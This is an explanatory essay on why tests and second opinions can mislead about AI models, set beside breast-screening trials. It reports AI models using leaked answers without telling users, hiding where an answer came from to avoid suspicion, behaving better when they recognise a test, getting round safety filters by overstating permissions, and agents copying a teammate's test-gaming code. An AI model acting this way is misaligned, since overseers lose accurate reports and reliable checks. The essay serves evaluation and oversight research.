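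Asking each question only once cannot distinguish between two models that are each right 97% of the time but fail in different ways. Suppose one always fails the same 3% of questions, while the other has a 3% chance of failing any question on any try. After four tries at each question, the first has answered 97% of them correctly every time, but the second only 89%. After 16 tries, the figures are 97% and 61%. Users could learn which questions not to ask the first model, and could remove most of the second model's errors by asking several times.

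The best five models seem closer to the second kind, since they managed every family at least once. But errors were also concentrated, with visual perception accounting for 73% of them. Giving models more time to reason helped much less there than with text.

Inconsistency matters most when a job has many steps. If a model has an independent 97% chance of getting each of 20 easy steps right, it will complete the job without an error only 54% of the time.

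The exam probably exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models, tested in May and June 2026, got it wrong at least once in four tries. The differences among the best models are also uncertain, because with 136 families a score can have a standard error of about 3 points.

### Questions that leak

Students sometimes get hold of an exam paper in advance. AI developers may accidentally train a model on a test's questions and answers, because people post them online and the training text comes from the web. Suppose a model can work out the answers to 40% of a test's questions, but has memorised the answers to 20% of all the questions from its training text. It will score 52% (the memorised 20% plus 40% of the other 80%).

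An examiner can detect leaked questions by keeping others private. If a model scores 52% on the public questions but about 40% on the private ones, the 12-point gap suggests a leak. Kelly's group wrote new questions for their exam and made only about a fifth of them public. However, outsiders cannot check that private questions are fair or that their answers are correct. The questions may not stay private either, because anyone who runs the test on a company's servers has to send them to the company.

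A test can also contain its own answers. Anthropic gave its models programming tasks in which the files included the solution, for example in a newer release of the same software. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used the leaked answer without telling the user. A good programmer might also reuse an existing solution, but an employer who didn't know it was reused would overestimate the programmer's skill.

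Examiners told Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, not to read certain database records, but it accidentally found an answer by writing a search that was too broad. According to Anthropic, the model submitted the figure without saying where it came from and, to avoid suspicion, gave a wider margin of error than it needed. Scoring its stated confidence would therefore not have measured how confident it actually was.

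### Models that recognise a test

Even a test with secret questions and correct answers can mislead if the model can tell it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. This ability is called evaluation awareness. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models often had it, and by then the problem was affecting what developers published.

That October, Anthropic decided not to give full results for one of its tests of Claude Haiku 4.5. The test put models in extreme situations where they might commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. The company explained that in all three kinds of situation the model had often said it was being tested, so it did not trust the results to show what the model would do in a real emergency (quoted in Willison, 2025).

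A model may also recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic checked Claude Mythos Preview for this with a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short English descriptions, such as "This appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation". It used the tool on automated audits, in which another model plays the user and tries to provoke bad behaviour, and excluded audits that openly mentioned testing. Signs that the model recognised a test, mostly unspoken, appeared in 7.6% of its turns, and another 9.4% were ambiguous.

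For comparison, Anthropic applied the same method to about 2,700 turns from its own staff's real programming sessions and found signs of test recognition in seven, or 0.3%. None of those sessions was a test, so this was a known-answer test of the method, and the seven were false alarms. Anthropic acknowledged that the false alarm rate may be higher in real work with higher stakes.

The 7.6% figure understates how common recognition was, since one moment of recognition could affect the rest of a conversation. About 29% of conversations contained unspoken signs of it. Rates were particularly high in scenarios about resisting shutdown, acting with great autonomy when the stakes were high, and discovering something dangerous or unethical. Developers most need to know what a model would do in these situations, which seldom arise in ordinary use.

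Later models from the same company seem to recognise tests more often. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use, based on its internal activity. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic used a new measure, the share of audits in which internal signals linked recognition of a test to something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the blogger cheema (2026), gives this share as 43%, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. The 43% is not comparable with the 7.6% or the 29%, because the methods differ.

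### How knowing about a test changes behaviour

People also behave differently when they know they are being examined. Radiologists read mammograms less well in David Gur's laboratory than in the clinic, where patients depended on them. Someone taking a driving test, though, will probably keep to the speed limit more carefully than usual.

A driving test checks both whether candidates can drive and whether they choose to drive safely. Knowing about the test does not help someone who cannot park, but a reckless driver can easily drive carefully until it ends. Similarly, recognising a test does not enable an AI model to prove a theorem, so a high score on a test of ability is still informative if the answers have not leaked. A test of whether a model will cheat or deceive is much less informative if the model recognises it.

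Low scores on tests of ability are less reliable, because a model might deliberately do badly to appear less dangerous. Anthropic had a grader model look for deliberate underperformance in 800 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities, most of them from a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual tendency to refuse harmful requests. The grader found no signs of underperformance that would have affected the results. The true rate of such cases is probably below 0.4% by the rule of three, provided that the grader would have noticed them.

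Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. Anthropic examined the internal activity of an early version of Mythos 5.1, mostly in conversations it had already flagged as concerning. In some conversations, the model appeared to recognise a test and behaved well. In others, it appeared to recognise that the examiners were checking whether it would refuse a harmful request, and it complied anyway. It may have complied because nothing real was at stake, in which case the test would overstate how badly the model behaves in real use.

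So the 43% for Mythos 5.2 could mean that the audits make the model look better or worse than it is. Cheema objects that Anthropic's system card gives little indication of the effect's direction or size.

A small experiment outside the company suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice gave models a task on which they were known to cheat, with and without a statement that it was part of a test of their behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 7% of the time with the statement and 34% without it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, at 53% and 57%. Peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and changed only one statement in one task. If the result holds more widely, a good score on a recognisable test of honesty would be much weaker evidence from the new model than from the old one.

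Models can also make the opposite mistake and take a real situation for a test, as in the four security exercises that led to break-ins at real organisations. Anthropic says the same outside partner built all four. The company has since begun measuring how often models take dangerous actions after concluding that a situation is not real. Mythos 5.1 took such actions significantly less often than Mythos 5. In its published principles, Anthropic asks its models to behave consistently whether or not they suspect a test, which would make both kinds of mistake less harmful.

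### Test cases from real use

One remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from real work, as airports do by adding fake weapons to baggage X-rays. Anthropic runs about 4,100 audit sessions on each model. Some of them start from real sessions by its staff, including ones in which a model had acted recklessly.

The company does this sparingly, for two reasons given in its card for Mythos 5.1. Using many versions of one real session could make the audit too narrow, and the earlier part of the session contains another model's words and decisions, which may not resemble what the new model would have written. Small flaws in the simulated computer systems can still reveal the test. Most of the audits are in English and few are very long, so they differ from much real use even when nothing reveals that they are tests.

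Another drawback of real cases is that someone has to establish the correct answer afterwards, whereas an examiner who invents a task can include the answer. Hospitals have the same problem with patients nobody has followed up.

### Unannounced checks on deployed work

Developers can avoid the artificial test by checking samples of the work a model does for real users. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, argues in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that tests before release should no longer be the main safeguard. It wants developers to release models in stages, monitor them in use, deal with incidents and seek renewed authorisation.

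When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company, it found that the model got around a safety filter or a faulty permission check in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. The model appeared to be trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. By the rule of three, a reviewer has to read about 30,000 randomly chosen outputs for a 95% chance of seeing a problem that occurs once in 10,000.

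Nobody can read that many closely, so companies use software to select which outputs to examine. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for further break-ins, it first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts this flagged, about 2% of the total. Because this checking is selective, the company could use the same remedy as a hatchery and closely examine a random sample of the other 98% to estimate how many incidents the scan missed.

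The search found all four incidents that the company already knew about. That was a very small known-answer test, so a method that caught only 47% of such incidents would still have had a 5% chance of finding all four. The evidence is even weaker if the people who designed the search had those incidents in mind.

Checking deployed work may also reveal harm only after it has happened. Monitoring conversations with the public raises a privacy question that testing with invented users does not. Monitoring may therefore work best when a company first releases a model to a small group of people who have agreed to be monitored and cannot do much damage.

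### Internal signals of recognition

An examiner could read a model's internal activity to learn which test results to distrust, but the methods are still imprecise. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic built a second detector from pairs of prompts that described the same situation, with only one prompt in each pair describing it as a test. The detector was noisy, and its results correlated only weakly with those from the English descriptions. In its August risk report, Anthropic listed as one limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

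Auditors could not solve this problem by discarding every audit in which a detector found that the model had recognised the test. They would be left with fewer of the high-stakes scenarios that models recognise most often, and would still have any audits in which the detector missed the recognition.

Researchers can learn more by weakening the signal and running the same audits again. Anthropic tried this on an early version of Mythos Preview by weakening three patterns of internal activity, associated with being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. As a control, it also weakened patterns unrelated to testing, such as one for the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, to check whether any interference would make the model behave worse.

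Reducing the test-related patterns moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly by making the model more willing to help users do harm. It had little effect on deception, seeking power or resisting shutdown. Changing the unrelated patterns had smaller or statistically insignificant effects. Even with its recognition of tests weakened, the model misbehaved less than two unmodified earlier Claude models.

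The experiment suggests that ordinary audits made that version look somewhat better behaved than it was. It probably understates the effect, because the researchers only weakened the signals. Stronger interference would have started to make the model's output incoherent. The released version of Mythos Preview may have responded differently from the early one they tested.

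## Second opinions on AI and from AI

A second radiologist is most useful when the two readers tend to miss different cancers. An AI system learns to read mammograms from millions of labelled images, and doctors learn differently, so the two may well make different mistakes. Several European screening programmes have tried using AI as an extra reader or in place of a second radiologist.

### The Swedish screening trial

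The MASAI trial randomly divided about 106,000 women in southwest Sweden into two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as usual. In the other, a commercial program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of the images at each score. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious spots on images that scored 8 or more.

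Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, explain why they used the second radiologist this way. In earlier studies of the same program, 87 to 90% of the cancers found at screening were among the tenth of images with the highest score. Their interim results showed 44% less reading, and Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, found the same saving in the full trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, then added the interval cancers, which came to light between screenings or within two years of the last one. The numbers of interval cancers below follow from their rates:

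| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The true effect could be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more.

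Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Random allocation should have meant that both groups started with about the same number of cancers, yet doctors eventually diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 50, so AI support probably found some cancers that would otherwise have gone undetected until the next screening or never caused trouble. Finding such cancers raises the share detected at screening, whether or not early diagnosis helps the woman. But most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the least aggressive type of in situ cancer did not increase.

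The trial tested a whole procedure, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the scores, the marks or the instruction to recall the riskiest 1% of women unless the alarm was obviously false. In both groups, the second radiologist could see the first one's verdict, as is normal in that region. AI support might have had a smaller advantage over blinded double reading, where the second radiologist does not see that verdict.

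### Radiologists who chose when to use AI

Germany's PRAIM study was larger but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared 260,739 women whose mammograms were read by at least one radiologist using AI support with 201,079 women whose radiologists did not use it. The 119 radiologists decided case by case whether to use the software. After adjustment, AI-supported reading found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for ordinary double reading, and led to slightly fewer recalls.

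The adjustment matters because the raw rates were 6.4 and 6.0. The software labelled more than half of all cases "normal" before anyone opened them. Some radiologists used it to read those cases, then switched to their usual program for the rest, which included most of the cancers. Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and had to change their planned analysis. They weighted the cases so that both groups had a similar mix of labels and radiologists. The randomised Swedish trial also found more cancers with AI, which makes the result easier to believe.

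The software also had a "safety net". If a radiologist judged a case normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, the radiologist got an alert with a marked spot to re-examine. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their minds 1,077 times, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Of the women recalled this way, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group. A second radiologist might have caught some of the 204 cancers anyway. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in cases the software had labelled normal.

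Selective checking limits what these figures can show. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts pointed to a real cancer. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on cases the software labelled normal, compared with 30 seconds on unlabelled cases, so they may have missed cancers that the software had also missed.

### What health services have decided

Denmark's Capital Region has used AI in routine breast screening since November 2021. According to Vejborg (2026), the AI system is the first reader of low-risk images and a radiologist is the second. Two radiologists read all other images, with help from AI but without seeing each other's verdicts. A radiologist always makes the final decision. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that with AI, Danish screening found 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women, up from 7.0, while false alarms fell from 2.39% to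 1.63% and the reading workload fell by a third. These figures compare periods before and after AI was introduced, so other changes may have contributed.

In November 2026 England began a £10 million trial of AI-aided breast cancer screening, called EDITH, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). At least one radiologist will read every image, and the health service will change its procedure only if reading with AI is shown to be as safe and effective as the current method (Zhang, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, 2026). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. Ireland's health service said in October that it was "exploring" AI for the same purpose (The Irish Times, *AI being examined for use in State's breast cancer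 screening*, 2026).

### When the AI suggestion is wrong

All these programmes rely on a radiologist to notice when the AI system is wrong. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested how well radiologists do this. They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

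| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

By Goldman's reasoning about experts who follow one another, a radiologist's agreement with an AI suggestion is weak evidence if the radiologist has already seen the suggestion. Suppose that the suggestion has a 90% chance of being right, and that radiologists who go wrong after a wrong suggestion have always copied it. A very experienced radiologist then agrees with 82.3% of right suggestions and 54.5% of wrong ones. Their agreement multiplies the odds that the suggestion is right by only 1.5, which raises the probability from 90% to 93%. Agreement from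 an equally accurate radiologist who had not seen the suggestion would raise it to about 98%. Agreement from an inexperienced radiologist who had seen it would leave the probability at 90%, because they agree with right and wrong suggestions equally often.

Real screening software is wrong less often than the suggestions in Dratsch's study were, but this may make its errors harder to catch. Radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare, and a good AI system's errors are also rare. Reviewers can't rely on explanations to help either, since heat maps did little for the clinicians whom Sarah Jabbour's biased model misled.

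People can also give AI too little weight. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2023 that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' diagnoses on average, although the predictions were more accurate than almost two thirds of the radiologists in the experiment. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and treated them as independent of their own readings, although both were based on the same image. The researchers concluded that a hospital would usually do better to give a case to either the AI system or a radiologist than to have them work together.

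Doctors who always work with AI may also become worse at checking it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the evidence that AI helps doctors find disease is strongest in colonoscopy and breast screening. But Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that at four Polish centres, doctors working without AI detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients may explain part of the fall.

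### Keeping the human verdict independent

The simplest protection is to have the radiologist decide first. PRAIM's safety net worked this way, because the alert appeared only after the radiologist had called a case normal. MASAI did so only in part, because its radiologists read each image before turning on the marks but could see the risk score throughout. A low score in MASAI or a "normal" label in PRAIM could have made radiologists less careful.

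Deciding before seeing an AI's advice has drawbacks. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with AI advice, and had some of them record a provisional answer before seeing it. Those who did were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Hospitals using this method may therefore need a rule that sends disagreements to someone else.

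In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, the radiologists never saw the AI result. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, an image with a high enough AI score went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had found it suspicious. Because the readings were independent, the researchers could compare different combinations of readers on the same women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist and the AI system together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. The AI system alone found 2% fewer, a difference that chance could explain.

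### Language models that make the same mistakes

People increasingly use one language model to check another because no human could read everything the models write. If both models make the same mistakes, this check is worth much less than it seems.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that both got wrong. With 71 models and four options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. With 349 models and mostly ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

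This measure leaves out how often two models fail on the same questions, which matters as well. Suppose that two models are each right 80% of the time, and that a user accepts an answer whenever they agree:

| | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, same wrong answer a third of the time | 4% | 1.3% | 2% |
| Independent errors, same wrong answer 60% of the time | 4% | 2.4% | 4% |
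| Errors correlated at 0.5, same wrong answer 60% of the time | 12% | 7.2% | 9% |

The second model still helps in the last row, since 20% of the answers the user accepts would otherwise be wrong. But someone who assumed the models' errors were independent would expect only 2% of the accepted answers to be wrong, when the actual figure is 9%.

Kim's figures probably exaggerate how much the models share mistaken beliefs. Multiple-choice questions include tempting wrong options, and human students would also choose some of these more often than others. Answer keys also contain mistakes. Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5% of the questions in the widely used set behind Kim's data had errors. When the key is wrong, two good models that both give the right answer may be counted as agreeing on a wrong one. This would affect the most accurate models most, because they make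 fewer real mistakes.

Shared training is the most likely cause of the rest. Developers take much of their training text from the same public websites, so their models can pick up the same misconceptions. They also use similar methods and sometimes train a model on another model's answers. However, Kim's group did not measure shared training data directly, and neither did Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and harder questions did not explain it. Both groups studied models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may differ.

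### AI judges and the models they resemble

Developers often have one model mark another's answers. They know a model may favour its own answers, but using a different model as the judge does not entirely solve the problem. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers from 39 others as right or wrong, without an answer key. They also gave the 39 models the same questions in multiple-choice form, to measure their real accuracy and how closely their mistakes resembled each judge's.

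Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model as correct, and 67% of those from one of Meta's Llama models. The smaller Qwen model had scored lower than the Llama model on the multiple-choice questions, 41% to 51%. After Goel's group controlled for accuracy, similarity and score were still correlated, at between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the judge.

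This can happen even if the judge isn't biased towards related models. Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time, and a judge passes 95% of right answers from both. The judge makes many of the same mistakes as the first model, so it passes 40% of that model's wrong answers but only 20% of the second model's. It will score the first model at 73% and the second at 65%, although they are equally accurate. Kim and colleagues found a related pattern in which judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. A judge that has the answer wrong will mark a better model's right answer as a mistake.

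Differences between models can be useful in training too. Goel's group trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had already learned a task. The larger models improved by 7.4 percentage points on average and ended up more accurate than the smaller ones. They tended to improve most on tasks where the two models had initially made different mistakes.

### Agents that copy a teammate's cheating

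AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as a code editor, now often work in teams and read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads among them. The agents had to write programs that passed a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code to satisfy the faulty test, for example by recognising it and returning the answer it expected, which the instructions forbade.

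Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. It cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, which labelled each program accepted if it had passed the tests and rejected if it had not. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some of that difference could have arisen because certain problems made all the agents more likely to cheat. But when Vaid planted an accepted cheat in the record, 81 of 84 agents cheated. Among other models, one accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times.

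Agents may have cheated because the label seemed to permit it or because they learned how from the code. Vaid found evidence for both. When agents were told in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% cheated instead of 96%. The label therefore mattered, but most agents still used the method despite the reversal.

Screening services try to prevent this problem by hiding the first reader's verdict. Second readers in England seem to have copied some of the recalls they could see, but the agents were influenced far more, and they picked up a way of breaking the rules. A radiologist loses little by not seeing a colleague's verdict, but agents that build on one another's code have to see that code.

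However, a team can keep its reviewer separate. In another experiment, a reviewer running on the same model as the workers read each program and approved only one of 172 cheats. Using the same model did little harm because the rule was clear and the reviewer had no program of its own to get past the tests. Yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected", cheated themselves. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats would stop this.

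Warnings worked best before a cheat had been accepted. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, but 82% did if it labelled the cheat as accepted. In networks of 256 agents without labels, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating did not always carry over to new problems. All 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on a second problem, but in a smaller experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not.

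### Settling disagreements with a true answer

One of the tests Vaid used to check whether a program was correct contained a wrong answer. Vaid recommends that a system label code "accepted" only after it has also passed tests the agents cannot see. Hidden tests can be wrong too, but an agent cannot tailor its code to a test it has not seen.

Kim and colleagues similarly recommend checking each combination of AI judge and model against known answers. If a sample shows that a judge passes 95% of a model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, a score of 73% from that judge corresponds to a true accuracy of (0.73 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40), or 60%. Each model needs its own sample because the same judge might pass only 20% of another model's wrong answers.

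Adding more judges is a poor substitute for true answers if they are all alike. When *n* judges are equally accurate and their errors correlate at *ρ*, averaging their scores reduces random error as much as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges would. With a correlation of 0.5, ten judges are worth 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand are worth less than two. Adding one judge with different training, such as a human specialist, may do more good than adding many similar models.

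A company could send a human specialist only the cases on which its models disagree, as English screening centres send disagreements to a third reader. That would save most of the specialist's time, but the specialist would never see the mistakes that the models share. In the invented example with correlated errors, shared mistakes made up 9% of the answers on which the models agreed. To find them, the company would also have to give the specialist a random sample of the cases on which the models agree, without showing the models' answers.
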